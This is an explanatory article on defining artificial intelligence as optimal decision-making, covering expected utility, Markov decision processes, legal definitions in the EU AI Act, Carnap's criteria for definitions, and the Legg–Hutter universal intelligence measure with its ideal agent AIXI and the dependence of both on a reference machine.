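# Artificial intelligence defined as optimal decision-making in formally specified settings

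## What it means to define intelligence as good decision-making

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that act or reason intelligently, but researchers have never agreed on what "intelligently" means. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions. In one family of definitions, which comes from economics, statistics and engineering, a system is intelligent to the degree that it makes good decisions in a mathematically described setting, where a stated objective determines what counts as good.

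A definition of this kind does not mention a mind, brain or body. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of a widely used textbook, Poole and Mackworth count worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents, along with robots and people, and judge them all by what they do. They are interested in thinking only when it leads to better actions.

### The parts of a decision problem

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything it interacts with, modeled mathematically as a rule that turns actions into observations and rewards. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to make the total large. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after any history of observations and actions.

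The definition refers to the agent's "history" because the current observation alone may not show which action is best. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how machines learn from reward, gives the example of an agent in a maze. A picture of a door could match many places in the maze, and each place may require a different action. An agent that reacted only to the picture would often go wrong, while one that kept track of its earlier turns could tell the doors apart.

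Most actions have uncertain results, so the agent needs a way to compare gambles. The standard one is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. For an action $a$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

and the best action is the one with the largest sum.

*One-Off Decisions*, by Poole and Mackworth, describes the usual way to assign the values $u(o)$. The best outcome gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets its value from the gamble between the best and worst that the agent considers equally good. If the agent is indifferent between some outcome and a gamble with a 35% chance of the best and a 65% chance of the worst, that outcome has a utility of 35. Utilities assigned this way reflect the agent's attitude to risk as well as its ranking of outcomes.

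Their worked example is a delivery robot that can take a short route past some stairs or a longer, safer one, and can wear protective pads that slow it down. They put the chance of an accident at 20% on the short route and 1% on the long one. The short route with pads scores highest, at 83, compared with 79.2 for the long route without pads.

A simpler robot chooses between a short route, worth 10 if it succeeds and −40 if it fails, and a long route that is always worth 4. If the short route fails with probability $p$, its expected utility is $10(1-p)-40p = 10-50p$, which is more than 4 whenever $p$ is below 0.12. At $p=0.1$ the short route's expected utility is 5, so the robot should take it.

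If it does and falls down the stairs, it still made the right decision, because the choice is judged by the probabilities, regardless of luck. The designer has to list the routes, put a number on $p$ and assign the three values before there is any fact about which route is the good one.

### Decisions that follow one another

One trip is a single decision, but most problems of interest are sequences of decisions, in which an action now changes the choices available later. The usual model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the description of the current state must include everything relevant about the past. The agent must also be able to observe that state. Murphy treats the MDP as a special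 case of a more general model in which the agent observes only part of the state.

The Bellman equation gives the value of a state in an MDP to an agent that acts as well as possible from there on:

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

On the left, $V^*(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. The term $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ there. The sum runs over every state $s'$ that might come next and weights the value of each by $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of landing in it. The symbol $\max_a$ means the agent takes whichever action makes the bracket largest. The equation is useful because the value of a state appears on both sides, which reduces a plan over a long future to one choice now plus the value of the state it leads to.

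The remaining parameter, the discount factor $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Murphy calculates that with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With $\gamma=0$, the agent maximizes only the next reward. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

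The delivery robot illustrates the equation. The routes and rewards are the same as before, with $p=0.1$, but the robot now returns to its depot after every successful trip to collect another parcel, and a fall puts it out of service for good. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and let $V$ be the value of standing at the depot. The short route is worth 5 now plus the discounted value of a 90% chance of returning to the depot, or $5+0.9\times0.9\,V$. The long route is worth $4+0.9\,V$. To solve for $V$, we start from a guess of zero, calculate the value of both routes, take the larger as the new guess, and repeat.

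| Pass | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.00 | short |
| 2 | 9.05 | 8.50 | short |
| 3 | 12.33 | 12.15 | short |
| 4 | 14.99 | 15.10 | long |
| In the limit | 37.40 | 40.00 | long |

The first pass gives the same result as the single trip, with the short route ahead by 5 to 4. From the fourth pass on, the long route is better, because the guess then reflects enough future parcels that a one-in-ten chance of losing them all outweighs the extra point. A robot that always took the long route would collect 40 in discounted reward, and one that always took the short route would collect about 26. With a discount factor below about 0.71, the short route would be best again. The robot's abilities and the rewards for a trip are the same as in the single-trip problem, so the best decision changes only because the description of what happens after a trip is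 different.

Repeating this calculation is called value iteration, and each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. The method works only if the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are few enough states to list. When the probabilities are unknown, reinforcement learning methods estimate values from experience. When the agent cannot see the whole state, an exact solution exists in principle, but Murphy calls the computation "wildly intractable".

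### How a theory of choice became a definition of intelligence

This mathematics was first developed for purposes other than explaining intelligence. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) gave economists the central result that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. Abraham Wald similarly recast statistics as choosing a rule for acting on data to keep the resulting losses small. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences among actions. Richard Bellman extended the theory to sequences of decisions in the 1950s.

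In *What Is AI?*, the first pages of the field's standard textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define intelligence in terms of a rational agent, which acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They call the scheme in which people supply an objective and the machine pursues it the "standard model", and they find it in several disciplines under different names. In engineering a controller minimises a cost, in operations research a policy maximises a sum of rewards, in statistics a decision rule minimises a loss, and in economics a decision maker maximises utility.

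In the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* takes from an earlier paper of Russell's, a perfectly rational agent is the function

$$f_{opt}=\arg\max_{f}V(f,\mathbf{E},U),$$

where $f$ maps what the agent has perceived to what it does, $\mathbf{E}$ is a class of environments, $U$ is the measure of performance and $V$ is the expected utility that results. Much of the later disagreement is about what to put in for $\mathbf{E}$ and $U$.

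Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. An agent can meet these conditions even if its preferences are pointless, and could maximise its expected utility by counting blades of grass. The theorem doesn't establish that intelligence consists in maximising expected utility well. Russell made that further claim by identifying intelligence with rationality, and it needs a separate argument.

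Russell and Norvig give two advantages of defining intelligence as rational action. The definition is more general than one based on correct reasoning, since a person who jerks a hand off a hot stove acts rationally without inferring anything. It is also mathematically exact, so engineers can sometimes derive a design that provably meets it, which is largely impossible when the aim is to imitate people. On this view, an agent needs to learn because learning makes its behaviour more effective. Poole and Mackworth instead list learning from experience and flexibility towards changing goals as separate conditions of acting intelligently. A system that was superb at one fixed task but never learned anything could therefore meet Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent for that task without meeting Poole and Mackworth's conditions.

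Russell and Norvig think the standard model is probably wrong in the long run, because it assumes that people can give the machine a complete and correct objective.

### Human likeness and the law

The oldest rival definition is based on resemblance to people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person. The machine passes if the judge can do no better than chance at telling them apart. This standard can conflict with good decision-making. A machine that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly is easy to tell from a person, so to pass the test it has to do worse at arithmetic than it could.

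Russell and Norvig defend defining intelligence by good decisions, rather than by resemblance to humans, with an analogy to flight. Engineers achieved flight once they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics, and textbooks don't define their goal as building machines that can pass for birds. The analogy is good up to a point, but everyone could already recognise flight, in a bird or a machine, by whether the thing stayed in the air. It is disputed whether intelligence can be recognised by good decisions in the same way.

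Legislators need a definition to settle which products a law covers. The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI system" in Article 3, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break that definition into seven elements. The system runs on a machine, operates with some degree of autonomy, and can but need not adapt after release. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, can influence a physical or virtual environment.

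Much of the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is close to the vocabulary of agents, and the Commission gives a cost function and a cumulative reward as examples of explicit objectives. But the definition sets no standard of performance, so a bad recruitment model is as much an AI system as an excellent one. The definition depends instead on how a system produces its outputs. *Recital 12* of the Act names the capability to infer as a key characteristic and excludes software that only executes rules written by people.

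The Commission has had trouble applying this to optimisation. It lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, but a few paragraphs later it excludes systems that speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, even when they use machine learning. One of its examples is a model that predicts network traffic and allocates a satellite's power and bandwidth. It reasons that such systems do not go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of that. It also excludes a chess program that uses minimax search to find the move with the best worst case and scores positions by a formula its programmers wrote, although such a program is a very plain example of a decision-theoretic agent.

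The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected as soon as the guidelines appeared. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) pointed out that the Commission itself describes the objectives of AI systems as optimising something, and argued that the age of a technique should be irrelevant. It also argued that logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the Commission cites in explaining the exclusion, falls within the law when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. The Commission kept the disputed wording in its July 2025 text. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

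The delivery robot shows how the two kinds of definition differ. Suppose an engineer works out the threshold of 0.12 on paper and programs the robot to take the short route whenever $p$ is below it. A second robot learns the same threshold over thousands of trips. The two robots behave identically, so they must receive the same grade under a definition based on good decisions. Under Recital 12, however, the second is very probably an AI system and the first very probably is not.

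### Carnap's four tests of a definition

Asking which of these definitions is the true one would be a mistake. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a similar problem with the word "probability", and in 1950 he described a method he called explication, which replaces a concept too vague for the purpose at hand with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, sets out the four tests he used to judge a replacement.

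- Similarity: the new concept should preserve the intended uses of the old one, though considerable differences are allowed.
- Exactness: the rules for using it should be clear enough to give it a place in a precise language.
- Fruitfulness: it should help people to state laws, prove theorems or connect one theory with another.
- Simplicity: among candidates that do well on the other three tests, the simplest is best.

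Carnap's criteria are each a matter of degree, and they can conflict. In his example, people once counted whales as fish in ordinary speech, but zoologists gave up some similarity to that usage because a concept that excluded whales was more useful in biology.

Wang applies the tests to definitions of intelligence. He argues that similarity rules out a definition that an ordinary human being would fail, and one so tied to human biology or history that nothing else could pass. It also rules out one so broad that it covers everything, since most people do not think a program that sorts a list is intelligent. Exactness rules out defining intelligence through "mind" or "understanding" unless someone defines those terms first. Wang warns that mathematics alone does not settle the matter, because people must still interpret a formal definition when they apply it. For example, people still argue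 over what probabilities are, despite the axioms of probability. He concedes that each researcher weights the tests subjectively when they conflict.

So the tests cannot settle which definition is best, and people who use them reach different conclusions. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) applies them to six definitions, including the optimisation of reward, and prefers one based on the ability to predict and to benefit from predictions. The tests can, however, show where a disagreement lies. The definition by good decisions is strong on exactness, and the spread of the standard model across four other disciplines is decent evidence of fruitfulness. It is vulnerable on similarity, because hardly anyone would call the robot with the hand-written threshold intelligent, even though it makes perfect decisions in its tiny world.

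The philosopher Peter Strawson raised the general form of this worry against Carnap, objecting that to replace a concept is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that the confusion often lay in the ordinary word, so a problem that disappeared when a more exact word replaced it had not been a real problem. That reply works well for whales. For intelligence, it depends on whether the replacement removes confusion or the thing people wanted to know about. The main positions differ on that question and on how to repair the simple definition.

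Proponents of the Legg–Hutter score grade an agent by its expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Proponents of bounded optimality ask only that a machine run the best-performing program of those it can run. Game theorists hold that when an agent acts among other decision-makers, a good policy is part of an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Engineers of distributed and autonomous systems want a high expected reward, but they also want others to have good grounds to rely on the system, and want it to perform acceptably when its model is wrong or someone interferes. Critics of all these definitions maintain that they leave out something essential to intelligence, however large the class of environments. Some doubt that anyone can specify the setting in advance, and others reject the reward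 hypothesis, the claim that a sum of rewards can express any goal.

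## Intelligence as average performance across all computable environments

If perfect decisions in a tiny world don't amount to intelligence, one remedy is to keep judging agents by their decisions but test them in a bigger world. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a score that covers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI, an agent that Hutter had defined in 2000, has the highest possible score.

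### From a survey of psychologists to one sentence

Shane Legg and Hutter began by collecting ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, stressed judgement and adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, who created another widely used test, wrote of acting purposefully, thinking rationally and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants from life.

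The definitions all describe someone interacting with an environment. They also tend to mention success, which implies a goal, and learning or adaptation, which implies that the person doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

Other definitions list particular faculties. For example, a statement signed by 52 experts includes reasoning, planning and abstract thought. Legg and Hutter agree that these matter, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities and point out that a machine might achieve the same effect through capacities that people lack.

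The survey supports Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition less than it appears to. They grouped these ten definitions together because they saw a similar perspective in them, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. Their own definition still fits a broad strand of psychology, and most of the later problems come from the mathematics.

### Goals, rewards and environments

To make the sentence exact, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give any agent a goal. Instructions in words would exclude agents without language, so Legg and Hutter used reward, as a trainer gives a dog treats. Because the rewards come from the environment, playing chess to win and playing chess to lose are different environments.

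In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, and a good agent will change its guess after seeing enough tosses.

Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. Suppose a hasty agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while a curious agent explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the hasty agent has about 90 and the curious one has 36, but the curious one pulls ahead after 640 steps. A fixed discount factor would settle the comparison, but it would also determine how far ahead the agent plans, about 20 steps for $\gamma=0.95$. Legg and Hutter wanted one measure without such a setting, so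 they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment's own rewards then determine how early rewards are weighted against late ones.

Within that limit, they allow every computable environment. These environments can involve chance, since a short program can compute the probabilities for a fair coin even though no program can predict how it will land.

### Why simpler environments count for more

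Infinitely many environments qualify, so they can't all have the same weight. Equal weights would also be a problem because the "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready implies, roughly, that all search methods do equally well when averaged equally over every possible problem. Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that it doesn't apply to their measure because their weights are unequal. That is correct, but it makes the measure depend heavily on the choice of weights.

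The weights in this average come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward the use of Occam's razor. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the step from this observation to a definition of intelligence.

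Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits:

$$K(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}.$$

Here $x$ is the string, $p$ is a program, and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. The reference machine $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing $U$ is much like choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$, because a short loop can print it. A trillion random bits almost certainly have a $K$ of about a trillion, because the program has to contain the bits.

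No program can compute $K$ for every string. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for a string would require knowing what every shorter program outputs, and no general method can determine which of those programs will finish.

A program can also describe an environment $\mu$, so the environment has a complexity $K(\mu)$. Legg and Hutter give it the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with each extra bit of description. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in the 1960s for predicting sequences. One way to understand the weight is to imagine feeding the machine coin flips instead of a program. The chance that the flips produce one particular 10-bit program is $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

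An environment's weight depends on how complex it is to describe, which can be quite different from how hard it is to do well in. For example, an intricate environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The Legg–Hutter score of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ is the set of all the admitted environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. To see how it works, suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

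| Environment | Description length | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Most complex | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5125 | 0.525 |

Agent A is excellent in the simplest environment and poor elsewhere, while agent B is decent everywhere. B would easily win on an unweighted average, by 0.67 to 0.40, but the weights favour the simplest environment so much that B wins only narrowly.

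Legg and Hutter check the score against a few simple agents. One that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing else. An agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. A longer memory raises the score further, and so does planning two steps ahead. The ranking makes sense as a measure of general ability, but it will seem odd to anyone who thinks playing superb chess takes more intelligence than keeping a table.

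Dimiter Dobrev, a Bulgarian computer scientist, proposed a rival formal definition in the 2000s. He first defined an AI as a program that copes with an arbitrary world no worse than a human would, and later replaced the human benchmark with a minimum test score. This definition sorts programs into AI and non-AI, so someone has to choose the passing score. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a graded measure, arguing that agents can be more or less intelligent and that any threshold would be arbitrary.

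### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

If the score is a weighted average of rewards, the best agent is the one that maximises that average. Hutter writes it in one line. At step $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $q$ is a program that might be the environment. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

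The last sum covers every program that would produce exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so shorter programs count for more. A program that contradicts anything the agent has already observed contributes nothing, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way.

The term in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. AIXI uses the remaining sums and maxima to plan backward from the final step to the present. At each step, it averages over what the environment might return and picks the best action. The Bellman equation also alternates between averaging and choosing, but AIXI uses whole histories instead of states, so it does not have to assume that the present state contains everything relevant.

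Suppose one step remains and only three programs matter, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The 1-bit program is ruled out because it predicted a blue light yesterday and the light was red. The 2-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the 3-bit program does the opposite. Going left is worth $\tfrac14$ and going right is worth $\tfrac18$, so AIXI goes left. If it had several steps left, it would also take into account what it might learn from each choice.

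The equation has no terms for language, vision or logic. Hutter expects AIXI to acquire such abilities when they help it collect reward, though he says most of these claims still need proof. He compares AIXI to a newborn animal because it starts with no knowledge of the world, and says that without a teacher it would run out of battery.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-authored, states that AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments under Solomonoff's prior. People often leave out this qualification when they call AIXI the optimal agent. AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, and an agent that specialises in one environment could easily beat it there.

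Other standards of optimality have fared worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went through the main ones.

| Standard | What it requires | AIXI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted average | No agent has a higher average under the chosen weights | Meets it, if the score and the agent use the same reference machine |
| Pareto optimality | No agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Meets it, but so does every other policy |
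| Correct prediction | Estimates of the value of its own policy become accurate | Meets it for the actions it takes, but generally not for the others |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero | Fails in some computable environments |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall itself shrinks to zero | No agent can do this in every computable environment |

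Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and this had counted in its favour. But Leike and Hutter show that the class of all computable environments is so large that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one of doing nothing. If a rival differs from a policy at some point, the class contains an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the policy's choice at that point and 0 forever after any other choice. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good as the policy in all of them.

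AIXI fails the weak asymptotic standard because it explores too little. It tries an unfamiliar action only when the expected gain, given its prior and observations, exceeds the expected loss. It stops trying the action once a good outcome seems unlikely enough, even if the action would have turned out well.

An agent called BayesExp, which adds exploration, does meet the weak standard. But Leike and Hutter doubt that the standard is a good one. To meet it, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by entering a trap, where all actions are optimal because none of them makes any difference. AIXI's failure to meet the standard therefore isn't clearly a defect, but it leaves the weighted average as the only substantial sense in which AIXI is best.

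### The choice of reference machine

Everything so far depends on the choice of $U$. A description of chess is a few symbols long in a programming language with a built-in command for chess, but takes pages in most others. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run a program that imitates any other, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most the length of the imitating program, for any string.

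The theorem helps less than it seems to, because adding to $K$ multiplies the weights. In the example of agents A and B, if another machine needs one more bit to describe each of the two more complex environments, the lengths become 1, 3 and 4 bits.

| Environment | New length | New weight | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| Middle | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.0875 |
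| Most complex | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.00625 | 0.050 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.481 | 0.388 |

A now clearly wins, even though neither agent has changed and no description has grown by more than one bit. If the imitating program is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

A poor choice of reference machine does little lasting harm to pure prediction. Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence, and a different machine changes that limit only by a constant, because the data keep arriving and correct a bad start. But an agent's data depend on its actions. For example, a delivery robot might start out nearly certain that the short route fails half the time, when the true rate is 5%. If it therefore always takes the long route, it never gets the observations that would correct its belief.

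Leike and Hutter turned this into a theorem. They take any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a large weight, and call the resulting prior dogmatic. While the agent follows the policy, this environment and the ordinary ones predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence ever counts against it and its weight never falls.

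With one setting of the construction, AIXI gives the trap a probability of 99%, so it expects just under 0.01 at most from disobeying, out of a maximum of 1. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. An agent with such a prior can stay forever on a slot machine that pays a little and never try the others. It can even predict bits less accurately than coin flips would, if the policy gets only every third bit right.

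The theorem contradicts Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that AIXI converges to the best possible performance wherever a general agent can, including in bandit problems and a broad class of MDPs. This convergence is not guaranteed without further assumptions about the reference machine.

The choice of machine affects the score just as badly. An AIXI built on one machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when scored on another. For any computable policy, including "do nothing", one can choose a machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

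A second construction, for agents with a finite lifetime, scrambles the agent's actions with random bits so that they don't affect its expected reward. All policies are then equally optimal. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

One reply is that nobody would choose such perverse machines. Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that the relative scores of agents can change with the machine. They proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected the choice among those to make little difference for highly capable agents. This is plausible, and Leike and Hutter's theorems prove only that bad machines exist, not that an ordinary programming language is one of them.

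It is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to define this by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also excludes fewer machines than one might hope. In the 99% example, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number of bits the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends partly on the complexity of the policy, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy.

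Another reply is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a time as if it were true. Because the agent sometimes acts on unlikely hypotheses, it tries actions that AIXI would avoid. This can fix the failure to learn, but the score still depends on the machine.

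The remaining option is to accept the dependence on the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter do when they call AIXI a "relative theory". This concedes a point Hutter made in 2012, when he praised AIXI as complete and contrasted it with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. Choosing a reference machine is also a way of choosing a prior. Someone who names a machine in advance still has an exact measure, but can't claim, as Legg and Hutter did in 2007, that it involves no subjective criteria.

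### Attempts to compute the score

Even with a fixed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is uncomputable and there are infinitely many environments. Researchers have approximated both the agent and the measure.

Hutter regarded MC-AIXI-CTW, a program Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, as the most powerful approximation of the AIXI agent at the time. It uses a method from data compression to predict what will happen next, and samples possible futures to choose an action. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. For 2011, this was decent evidence that one can build a working agent based on AIXI, at least for small games.

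To approximate the measure, Legg and Veness tested agents in environments generated by random programs for a very simple universal machine. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem. They had hoped that a simple, natural machine would give sensible results, and found that it did, even with small modifications. But they called this a single data point, since they had tried only one basic design.

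A more recent test keeps the idea of complexity and changes the machine. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, published in October, revives his C-test of the late 1990s, which asked people to continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j. To get round the uncomputability of $K$, he uses a variant by Leonid Levin:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p)+\log_2\tau(p)\},$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps that the program runs. A short program that takes forever no longer counts as simple. The quantity also has a practical meaning. A systematic search through all programs finds the answer within about $2^{\ell(p)}\cdot\tau(p)$ steps, and $Kt$ is the logarithm of that number.

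Hernández-Orallo uses a language model as the reference machine and plain English descriptions as its programs. One of his sequences is Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A program for a bare Turing machine would have to contain a map, but a language model already encodes the geography, so a few words are enough. The length of a description in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to it given the visible part of the sequence. The test adds to this length the logarithm of the number of tokens the model uses.

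Each item must also have only one defensible answer, so the test excludes a sequence if another rule of similar complexity fits the visible terms but continues differently. The reference model must also produce the right continuation when given a hint, which lets a small model check questions that much stronger models can't solve without the hint.

Of 151 candidate items, 51 passed all the filters with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo gave these 51 items to twelve language models. Difficulty in bits predicted failure well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. The models' ability on this scale correlated fairly well with an independent index of AI capability (+0.76 for the ten models the index covers). Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed most of the hardest items, which ranged from about 190 to 380 bits.

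His results also include a small real case of A and B changing places. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol stays above two thirds up to 129 bits, and that of Claude Fable 5.1 up to 116. With Phi-4, another small model, the figures are 125 and 130, so the order reverses. The reversal may not mean much, since the gaps are small and only 38 items remained with Phi-4. The broad ranking, from tiny models to frontier ones, stayed much the same. Legg and Hutter predicted roughly this for reasonable machines, where large differences would persist after a change of machine but small ones might not.

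The C-test doesn't compute the Legg–Hutter score, because its sequences don't change in response to what the model does. Legg and Hutter made this criticism of the original version in 2007, arguing that success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step. His choice of machine also biases the test toward English and a largely Western culture, as he acknowledges. This bias is odd in a universal measure, but it is explicit, and anyone can substitute another model.

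### The score in *From AGI to ASI*

In June 2026 the score reappeared in *From AGI to ASI*, where Genewein and colleagues ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. By their concrete standard, ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and perhaps do so ten times faster. AIXI is the upper limit of the scale, which real systems can only approach.

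The Legg–Hutter score puts these points on one continuous scale. Genewein and colleagues argue that they therefore don't need sharp thresholds, only a large gap in score between AGI and ASI. They stress that they don't use the score literally, and nobody has calculated it for a person. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether a human would score highly, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Where AGI falls on the scale is therefore an informal judgement.

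Genewein and colleagues use trends in computing to estimate how fast AI will move along the scale, because the score does not measure this. Each year, computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply effective computation by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion.

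They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel:

- Developers could keep scaling up computation, models and data, though it is unclear how much ability each increase buys.
- Researchers could find a new kind of algorithm, which is very hard to forecast.
- Superintelligence could emerge from large numbers of AGI agents working together.
- AI systems could speed up AI research, including the research that improves them, and progress might then explode or might fizzle out.

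The theory of AIXI, which combines a universal predictor with a planner, is relevant to the first route. On one view, training a large model to predict the next word across a large and varied body of text is a limited approximation of that predictor, and the software that turns a model into an agent supplies some of the planning. Genewein and colleagues take this as some reason to think that present methods could achieve a great deal, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and concede that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI.

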